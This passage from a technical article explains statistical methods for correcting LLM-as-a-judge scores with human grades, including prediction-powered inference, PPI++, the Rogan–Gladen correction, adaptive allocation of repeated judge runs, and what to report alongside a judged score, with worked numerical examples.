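Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reduced the error in the average estimated win rate for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell similar models apart.

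### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same data but is simpler because it estimates the judge's average error instead of its sensitivity and specificity. People passed 200 of the 300 answers and the judge passed 210, so the judge's pass rate was 3.3 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 70% pass rate on the other 5,000 answers again gives about 67%.

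A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 5,000 − judge's pass rate on the 300)

A weight λ of 1 gives the simple version, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends mainly on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.75. All four methods that use human grades give 67% in this example, but with different margins:

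| Method | Estimate | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 5,000 answers | 70% | ±1.3, ignoring the judge's errors |
| People only, 300 answers | 67% | ±5.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 67% | ±4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67% | ±3.8 |
| PPI++ | 67% | ±3.5 |

Prediction-powered inference needs human grades on a random sample of the system's answers. If the evaluator instead uses an existing set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the judge passes 95 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. That is 57.5% of the set, 7.5 points above the true 50%. Subtracting 7.5 points from the judge's 70% pass rate for the system gives 62.5%, which is too low because the set has a larger share of wrong answers than the system normally gives. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 67%, since it measures the judge separately on right and wrong answers.

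Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results don't influence which answers people grade next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to rankings where earlier votes determine which systems people compare next.

### How many human grades a judge can save

In the example, PPI++ with 300 human grades is about as precise as 680 human grades alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited judge verdicts, an evaluator needs at least 1 − *r*² times as many human grades as without a judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here *r*² is 0.60, so the judge can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most 60%.

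They also prove that *r*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested system's answers. The judge can then reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half. This limit doesn't apply to the example because the judge is right on 90% of the answers and the system on only 67%. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same judge could reduce the number by only a third.

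The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the possible saving in human grades exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. High agreement with human graders doesn't guarantee a saving. If nearly all the answers are right, a judge that passes every answer agrees with humans almost every time but saves no human grades. A judge can save more when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the judge has a reference answer.

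ROUGE can replace the judge in the same calculation, but it saves few human judgments. Chaganty and colleagues used an equivalent method in 2018 and found a gain of about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time. That fits the correlation of 0.31 they measured for ROUGE-L on single answers, since 0.31² is about 0.10.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than using the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when it helps, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If a system is right half the time and the judge recognizes right and wrong answers equally well, the judge must be correct at least 85% of the time for the correction to improve precision. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when the human grades are a random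 sample.

### Reusing human grades for another system

Human grades for one system's answers may not be valid for correcting the judge's scores for another's. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers from both system X and system Y, but rejects 80% of X's wrong answers and only 60% of Y's, because Y's are more convincing.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 70% | 66% |
| Judge passes | 72.5% | 76.3% |
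| Corrected with X's error rates | 70% | 75% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 70% | 66% |

Using X's rates for both systems makes the worse system look better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with real answers to biology questions, and the interval around the wrong result excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends checking *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.75 in the earlier example and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimated rates. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies an error by about 11.

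People therefore need to grade some answers from every system in the comparison. If *J* clearly differs between systems, each system needs its own correction. Similar values of *J* don't prove that systems can safely share a correction, because sensitivity and specificity can differ in opposite directions and leave *J* unchanged.

### More runs where scores vary

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) run the judge more times on the answers whose scores vary most. They aim to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score, measured against the average the judge would give over unlimited runs.

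If the evaluator knew the variance of each answer's scores, they could give each new run to the answer with the largest variance divided by its number of runs so far. Each answer's final number of runs would then be proportional to its variance. Suppose two answers have variances of 0.04 and 0.36, and the budget is 20 runs. With 10 runs each, the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.19. With 2 and 18 runs, both are 0.14, which cuts the larger error by a quarter.

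In practice the variances are unknown, so the full algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them as it goes:

1. Run the judge the same number of times on every answer.
2. Estimate each answer's variance and raise the estimate to allow for chance, since a few similar scores can make an answer look more settled than it is.
3. Give the next run to the answer with the largest raised variance divided by its number of runs.
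4. Update the estimates and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Average each answer's scores.

For *K* answers and a budget of *B* runs, the researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most a constant times:

√((sum of the variances / *B*) × ln(4*KB*/δ))

If every answer gets the same number of runs, the corresponding bound depends on *K* times the largest variance instead of the sum of the variances. The method therefore helps most when a few answers have much larger variances than the rest, and it doesn't help when all the variances are equal.

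To test it, the researchers collected 30 ratings from two small judges for each of 1,000 answers, then simulated new runs by drawing from these ratings. The table shows the largest error for GPT-4.1 nano.

| Quality rated | Equal runs, 50,000 | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 | Equal runs, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| Correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| Verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
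| Complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many runs as equal allocation to reach the same error. Across both judges, ROBIN-HOOD with half the budget did better than equal allocation with the full budget in four of eight comparisons and worse in the other four. When both methods used 50,000 runs, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% lower.

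The proof doesn't cover these experiments because it requires 16 ln(4*KB*/δ) initial runs per answer, which would be about 385 here, or 385,000 in total. The researchers used about 20 per answer and chose δ by trying different values. A poorly chosen δ cut the initial runs to about 11 per answer, and the advantage had almost vanished by 50,000 runs.

Even 20 runs per answer is more than most evaluators can manage, so the method suits small sets in which every score matters. Evaluators who want a system's average should judge more answers rather than score the same ones repeatedly. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across answers, and repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6. Judging 400 answers once each gives a standard error of 0.10, while judging 40 answers ten times each gives 0.32.

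### What to publish with the score

*LLJ Cards* has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the whole process of using a judge:

| Card | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Context | the task, the source of the answers and who will use the results |
| Evaluation criteria | how the evaluator defined and checked each criterion, and what it misses |
| Prototyping | the models and prompts tried, their results and why the search stopped |
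| Pipeline | the final model, the full prompt and how replies became scores |
| Evaluation | how well the judge did, results for separate groups of answers and plans to check it again |

The prototyping card is especially useful because evaluators often omit this information. If someone tries ten prompts, keeps the one that best matches 100 human grades, and reports the judge's agreement on those same 100 answers, they will probably overstate its accuracy. Measuring agreement against a fresh set of human grades avoids this.

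The cards ask how the final score was computed but don't list the numbers that each method in this section needs. Evaluators can add them:

| Method | Numbers to add |
|---|---|
| Rule, then judge | how many answers the rule accepted, and how many of those a person checked and found wrong |
| Random sample | how the evaluator drew it, its size and the confidence interval |
| Correction with human grades | the judge's raw pass rate, and the four counts of right and wrong answers that it passed and rejected, for each system |
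| Repeated runs | the number of runs for each answer and the rule for assigning them |

The four counts used for the corrected score of 67% are 190, 10, 20 and 80. A reader can use them with the raw pass rate of 70% to check the result or apply a different correction.
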